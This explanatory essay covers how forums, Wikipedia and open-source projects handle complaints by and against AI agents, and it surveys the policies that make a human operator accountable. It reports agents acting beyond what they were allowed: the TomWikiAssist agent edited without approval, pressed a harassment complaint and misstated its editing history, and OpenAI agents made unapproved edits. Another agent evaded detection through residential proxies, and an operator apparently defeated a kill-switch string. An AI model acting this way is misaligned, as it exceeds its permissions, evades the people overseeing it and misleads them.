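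In early 2026, an agent on Moltbook announced that it had "filed a lawsuit" against its owner over emotional distress and unpaid overtime, according to The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror*. The post alone does not show that a suit was filed. People also bet on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human in an American court by the end of February, and a page on Struct records $663,000 in trading. The last trades put the chance at about 99.9%, but the page names no case. The rules also counted a lawsuit that a human filed for an agent, even if the court threw it out. Anyone who had bet on "Yes" could profit by filing one, so the market is poor evidence that an agent had decided to sue anybody.

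In March 2026, the Vermont Superior Court ruled in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC*, a case Brunell had brought on behalf of AI systems. He asked for an emergency order to stop OpenAI from changing its software. He said the update would harm or destroy four autonomous entities he had found in the software, and that he was acting as their guardian.

Judge Daniel Richardson refused the request. He wrote that it skipped "several ontological and legal steps", such as showing that the entities existed as autonomous beings, had rights that outweighed OpenAI's control of its own software, and could appoint Brunell to represent them. But he didn't need to decide any of this, because Brunell had no legal relationship with the entities and wasn't a lawyer, and a person generally can't go to court over somebody else's rights.

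The judge treated Brunell's own complaint separately. Brunell said the update would cost him income, and Richardson regarded Brunell's access to the software as a matter of contract. Money could make up for that kind of loss, so it didn't justify an emergency order, but the judge said he would hold a hearing once Brunell had formally notified OpenAI of the case.

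## How should moderators handle complaints by and against agents?

The judge in Vermont could first ask who was entitled to speak for an AI system, but the volunteers who run a website or a software project usually have to act while the agent is still posting and nobody knows who operates it. They can't award damages, but they can delete a post or block an account within minutes, and they write their own rules.

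### Three ways to respond to misconduct

Suppose the cycling agent calls a moderator a corrupt little tyrant on the site's forum. The site's staff could treat the account as they would a person's, by quoting the rule against insults, giving a warning, reading the agent's reply and suspending the account if it did the same again. They could instead hold the operator to the rules, by asking them to explain the post and change the agent's instructions, and penalising them if the insults continue. Or they could delete the post and block the account without discussing it with anyone.

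| | Treat the account as a person | Hold the operator to the rules | Close and block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in stopping harm | Slow, because warnings come first | Slow, unless the staff pause the account while they wait | Fast |
| Volunteers' time | High, since the agent can argue indefinitely | Moderate, but high if the operator is hard to find | Low, apart from appeals |
| Fairness to a careful operator | Mixed, since the operator may never hear of the warning | Good, since the operator can explain and fix the fault | Poor, since careful and careless operators get the same treatment |
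| Incentive to supervise | Weak | Strong, if the operator has something to lose | Some, but also an incentive to hide the agent |

Arguing with an agent is a poor use of volunteers' time, because it can write a thousand-word defence in seconds and somebody then has to read it. Wikipedia's volunteers have little time to spare for this. According to Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers* (2026), the English edition has slightly more than 800 administrators, the elected volunteers who can block accounts and delete articles, down from almost 1,800 in 2011.

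But moderators who block on suspicion will sometimes block a person. Ryan McGrady, the researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, analysed two decades of Wikipedia's moderation records and found changes that seemed to protect article quality while making it harder to recruit and keep new volunteers. He was not studying AI agents, but a newcomer whom moderators mistake for a bot and block without a hearing is unlikely to come back, so it makes sense to treat a doubtful account as a person's until there is good evidence that it isn't.

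The staff can also combine these responses. They can block an obvious agent at once, post a standard message, and lift the block if a human comes forward and fixes the fault. That stops the harm quickly, and a careful operator loses only a few days of posting. (Matplotlib's maintainers made a different combination, reasoning with the agent while holding its deployer responsible.)

No measured evidence shows that any of these approaches works better than the others. The judgments in the table come from reasoning and a few cases. To test them, someone would have to compare similar communities that use different approaches, counting volunteer hours, humans blocked by mistake, and operators who came back with a new account.

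### Rules that already name a human

Many communities already have rules on who answers for an agent, so they don't need a new theory to decide it. The version of GitHub's *Terms of Service* in effect since April 27, 2026 allows only a human to create an account. That human may also set up a "machine account" for automated tasks by accepting the terms on its behalf and giving a valid email address. Several people may direct the machine, but "the owner of the Account is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions".

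GitHub can enforce this by removing content or closing accounts. However, ordinary users don't have to give their real names, so a maintainer can tell from the terms that a responsible human exists, but not who it is. The terms also allow each person only one free machine account, which would limit an operator's ability to replace a blocked agent if GitHub noticed that the same person ran both accounts.

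Wikipedia's bot policy is more demanding. It provides that "The contributions of a bot account remain the responsibility of its operator", who must also repair any damage. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. Before the bot starts work, the operator must describe its task precisely, and a group of experienced volunteers usually watches a short trial before approving it.

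Under Wikipedia's bot policy, anyone who has a problem with a bot is supposed to contact its operator, and operators should not use the bot's account to answer messages about the bot. Any administrator may summarily block an account that performs automated tasks without approval. For suspected bots, the policy recommends an indefinite "soft" block, which stops the account but lets the person behind it edit under another one. The group that approves bots has no authority over operators' behaviour, and disputes about it go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution.

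Open-source projects have been adding similar rules for AI. LLVM, a widely used collection of tools for building compilers, had managed without a formal policy on nuisance contributions until AI-assisted ones increased during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Under LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors may use any tool they like, but "there must be a human in the loop" who reads everything before asking others to review it. "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable", so maintainers don't have to consider an agent's claim that the code was its own work. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, although the project has exempted one bot that maintains build files.

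A maintainer who suspects a violation pastes in a standard reply that asks the contributor to justify the submission. If the discussion isn't getting anywhere, maintainers can label it "extractive", meaning it takes more of their time than it is worth. If the contributor doesn't improve it, they ask moderators to lock the conversation. This is close to the third response in the table, but it gives a human a chance to answer. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy*, from an organisation that teaches computing skills to researchers, also supplies a standard reply and doesn't allow contributions by agents.

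Each change to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the submitter certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", and makes the human who signs responsible for reviewing the code and for the contribution as a whole. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool. Sasha Levin, who pushed for the document at a meeting of kernel maintainers in 2025, promised to write the rules down but did not commit to enforcing them, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

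The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, begins "You are responsible for any code you submit". It requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and rejects code that they can't explain themselves. silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's but expressly forbids agents from submitting code autonomously. Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* avoid having to detect AI use by letting maintainers close unproductive requests "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not" and block people who keep sending them.

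Careless people don't read written policies, as Paul Norman pointed out in a discussion among OpenStreetMap's developers (Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*). Norman had considered being stricter with code that failed the project's automated tests, but found from the data that most AI-generated pull requests passed. Automated tests alone would therefore not spare volunteers much work.

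### "Tom" and the Wikipedia editors

In early March 2026, an account named TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the text as AI-generated and flagged it on March 6. The account soon admitted to being an AI agent, built with Claude and OpenClaw. It also stated on its user page that it took responsibility for checking the accuracy and sourcing of everything it wrote.

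Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer administrator, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, so the block didn't depend on whether Tom's articles were any good. Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Its broader ban on AI-written article text came two weeks after the block, after editors voted 40 to 2 for it, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

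A blocked account can usually still write on its own talk page, where editors discuss its conduct. A few days after the block, Lebleu went there to ask what the agent was for, and other questions followed, several of which TomWikiAssist (2026) lists in the blog post *The Interrogation*. Editors asked who ran the account, what research project it belonged to, and whether it had decided to edit Wikipedia itself or been told to by its operator, whom it called Bryan. The agent answered that Bryan had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles, and that he hadn't reviewed its edits before they went live. It declined one editor's request to identify Bryan's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts.

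The post calls the block fair but the questioning strange. It describes the agent as "Not quite a bot. Not quite a person", and says no role on Wikipedia fits it. The post is wrong about the bot policy, which defines a bot as software that needs no further human decisions once somebody has launched it. An agent whose operator picks a direction and leaves the rest to the software fits that definition well. But its task didn't fit the policy, which generally forbids unsupervised bots from making changes that need human judgment, such as correcting spelling. A request to let a bot write whole articles unsupervised would have had little chance of approval.

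So the answer to Lebleu's question about who had decided what did not change who was responsible for the edits. The question was still worth asking, because an operator who ordered a thousand articles made a different mistake from one whose agent went to the site without being told to, and the editors would want different assurances from each.

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based financial software. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that he thought important material was missing from Wikipedia and that the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. According to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026), he had stopped monitoring the agent closely after its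 first few edits and thought some of its articles were quite strange.

Gizmodo concludes that the agent was performing personhood at its owner's behest. That slightly overstates the evidence, since suggesting a blog post isn't the same as dictating it. But anyone who read the post as the agent's spontaneous protest didn't know that its owner had suggested it, and only Jacobs could have told them.

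### The agent's complaint against an editor

*The Interrogation* leaves out the agent's own complaint. On its talk page, the agent accused an editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots. It called the editor's use of a "kill switch" harassment, and described requests for its operator's identity as an attack on a private individual. Because it was blocked, it couldn't post the complaint on the noticeboard where administrators deal with misconduct, so it asked any uninvolved editor to post it there. An administrator responded by removing the agent's access to the talk page.

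That was a reasonable way to end the conversation, but some of the three charges were stronger than others. Editors were entitled to ask who operated the agent, because the bot policy requires a bot's page to identify the operator's Wikipedia account. But the policy does not require a LinkedIn profile, and Wikipedia has strict rules against exposing editors' real names. Jacobs, who objected to the attempts to identify him, therefore had at least an arguable complaint. The agent was poorly placed to make that complaint for him because it had named him itself.

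The kill switch was a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude. An editor posted it before the block and the agent stopped posting, but the string had no effect when an editor tried it again later. The editor whom the agent had accused then searched the public record of changes to the agent's code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. If that change was a response to the first attempt, somebody was watching the agent during the dispute and chose to keep it posting.

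Trying to stop an unapproved bot isn't harassment, but the string is a clumsy way to do it because it may also interrupt anyone else who uses Claude to read the page. The Wikipedian, for example, used Claude to analyse the long talk pages in this case. An administrator can instead block the agent, which stops it from posting whatever model it runs on and affects nobody else.

It is hard to see whom the insult wronged. A site can still ask its volunteers not to use such words, partly because a volunteer may be wrong about who is behind an account.

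*The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a Wikipedia rule that suits complaints like this one. Editors may close a new discussion if it wasn't opened by a human willing to make the point in their own words, and may reopen it once a human does so. Jacobs could have made the complaint about his privacy himself, and an editor could then have considered it without deciding what Tom was.

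### Working through a complaint

Suppose the cycling agent posts instructions for fitting a bicycle chain, and a moderator deletes them as spam. The site allows agents to post. The agent files a complaint saying that the instructions were correct and that the moderator takes money from a rival brand, then repeats the accusation in four forum threads.

The staff should first save the deleted post, the complaint, the forum threads and the moderator's log, with times, and ask the operator to keep the agent's instructions and logs. They should do this because somebody may edit these records later, and an agent's own account of events may be unreliable. An agent called Tom, for instance, wrote on March 12 that it had been editing for weeks, while The Wikipedian dates its first edits to the first week of March. The account's edit history would show which is right.

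Next, the moderators pause the agent's account, because its accusation is already in four threads and could be in forty by the evening. They would not need to do this if the agent had only sent one polite appeal through the proper form. Suspending a person for complaining would be alarming, because it would punish them and discourage others from complaining. Pausing the agent does neither, provided its operator can still write to the staff.

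Moderators then ask the agent's operator to come forward. A suitable message might read, "We have paused this account. If you run it, please write to us from your own account within seven days and tell us whether you support this complaint." They should send it through more than one channel, because it may reach only the agent. An editor once emailed TomWikiAssist's account to ask "Is this Bryan?", and the agent read the email and decided not to reply.

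A reply from "the operator" may also come from the agent. The staff can't rule this out by asking questions, because a language model can answer them. It is better to ask for a phone call, or for a message from an account with a few years of ordinary activity, whose owner would lose something by lying. Neither is foolproof, but a cycling forum doesn't need as much proof as a bank.

While the staff wait, someone other than the accused moderator checks the chain instructions against a repair manual. If the instructions are correct and weren't advertising, the staff restore the post, whether or not an operator ever appears, because cyclists will read it. If the agent has linked to an invoice as evidence for its accusation about money, the staff should look into it as they would an anonymous tip. If the agent has only asserted the claim, they can ask the moderator about it and, if they find nothing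 to support it, say so in the threads where it appeared.

Whatever they find, any remedy should go to a human, and any penalty should fall on one.

| Finding | What the staff do | Who gains or bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions were correct | Restore the post and explain the mistake to the moderator | Readers gain, and so does the operator |
| The moderator deletes all posts by agents, against the site's policy | Tell the moderator to follow the policy, and review earlier deletions | Operators whose posts were wrongly deleted gain |
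| The accusation about money was false | Remove it, publish a correction, and require the operator to retract it and approve future posts | The moderator gains, and the operator bears it |
| The operator ignores these conditions | Ban the operator from running agents on the site | The operator bears it |

The first and third findings can both be true, since the agent may have been right about the chain and wrong about the moderator. The operator shouldn't be able to use one finding to offset the other.

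### When no operator appears

If the seven days pass without an answer, the staff should leave the account blocked, close the complaint, and keep any correction they have already made. They can reopen the complaint if a human comes forward later. They lose very little by closing it, because they have already dealt with the part that could help readers.

Staff should not publish a guess about who the operator is. A name that the agent supplies may be wrong. The Wikipedian reports that Wikipedia's editors could not be sure whether a human was responsible for revealing Tom's operator or whether the agent had made the name up. An innocent person with the same name would have a much stronger complaint than the agent. Staff can instead report the account to the company that hosts the agent's blog or code, which may have an email address or payment details, and keep the record in case the moderator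 decides to sue.

Even when the likely operator is a well-known company, it may not come forward. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without approval, some apparently meant to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation was concerned about how much effort it took to uncover this, and that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

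A cycling forum can't count on Reuters. It can write to the company's security team and compare logs with other sites that had the same visitors, but it may have to settle for blocking the traffic.

### Labels, linked accounts and registers

Some of these difficulties would disappear if agents had to identify themselves or their operators. The least demanding proposal is to label agents. After its investigation, the Wikimedia Foundation asked AI companies to at least make their systems easy for site owners to identify. Software already sends websites a line of text identifying itself, called a User-Agent, and Wikimedia has a policy on this. Labels would let people stay anonymous and help sites apply different rules to agents and people. But software can easily send a false label, and even an accurate one may not help moderators find a human.

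The next step is to link the agent to its operator's account, as Wikipedia's bot policy requires. This seems the best compromise for most communities. The operator may be known only by a pseudonym, but the account has a history, and staff can message, restrict or block it.

Stricter proposals, such as Schiavi's human-of-record and the registration scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, would put the operator's real identity on record. That would help a victim like Shambaugh more than a pseudonym would, but it could seriously harm other people. McGrady notes that governments outside the United States have arrested and imprisoned Wikipedia volunteers. A volunteer in such a country who runs a harmless bot to tidy references would have good reason not to put their name on a public register. They might not trust a private one either, since governments can demand records and hackers can steal them.

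Operators can easily evade all of these schemes. On March 19, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and used residential proxies, routing its traffic through home internet connections to look like an ordinary visitor. An operator can also let an agent post from their own account, or pay someone else to register it. One editor in Wikipedia's discussion of agents was willing to bet that any participant could build an agent that edited undetected.

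Registration would therefore reach mainly people who were already willing to register, unless it offered them something in return. Wikipedia offers a small incentive by lifting some technical limits on approved bots. A site that bans all agents offers none. After Tom's case, Lebleu said that editors had been fortunate that the agent was open about what it was, because others have an interest in hiding it to avoid a ban. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) reports that the chat network reaffirmed a ban on agent software that could "wander", after agents had caused trouble for their own administrators, but also considered requiring some bots to mark themselves as bots.

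A ban may still be right for a site whose volunteers have no time to review agents' work. Nobody has measured whether identifiers or registers reduce misconduct by agents, or how many operators would comply. A small community could start with an easier step than either, adding a field to its sign-up form for the username of the person who will answer for the account.
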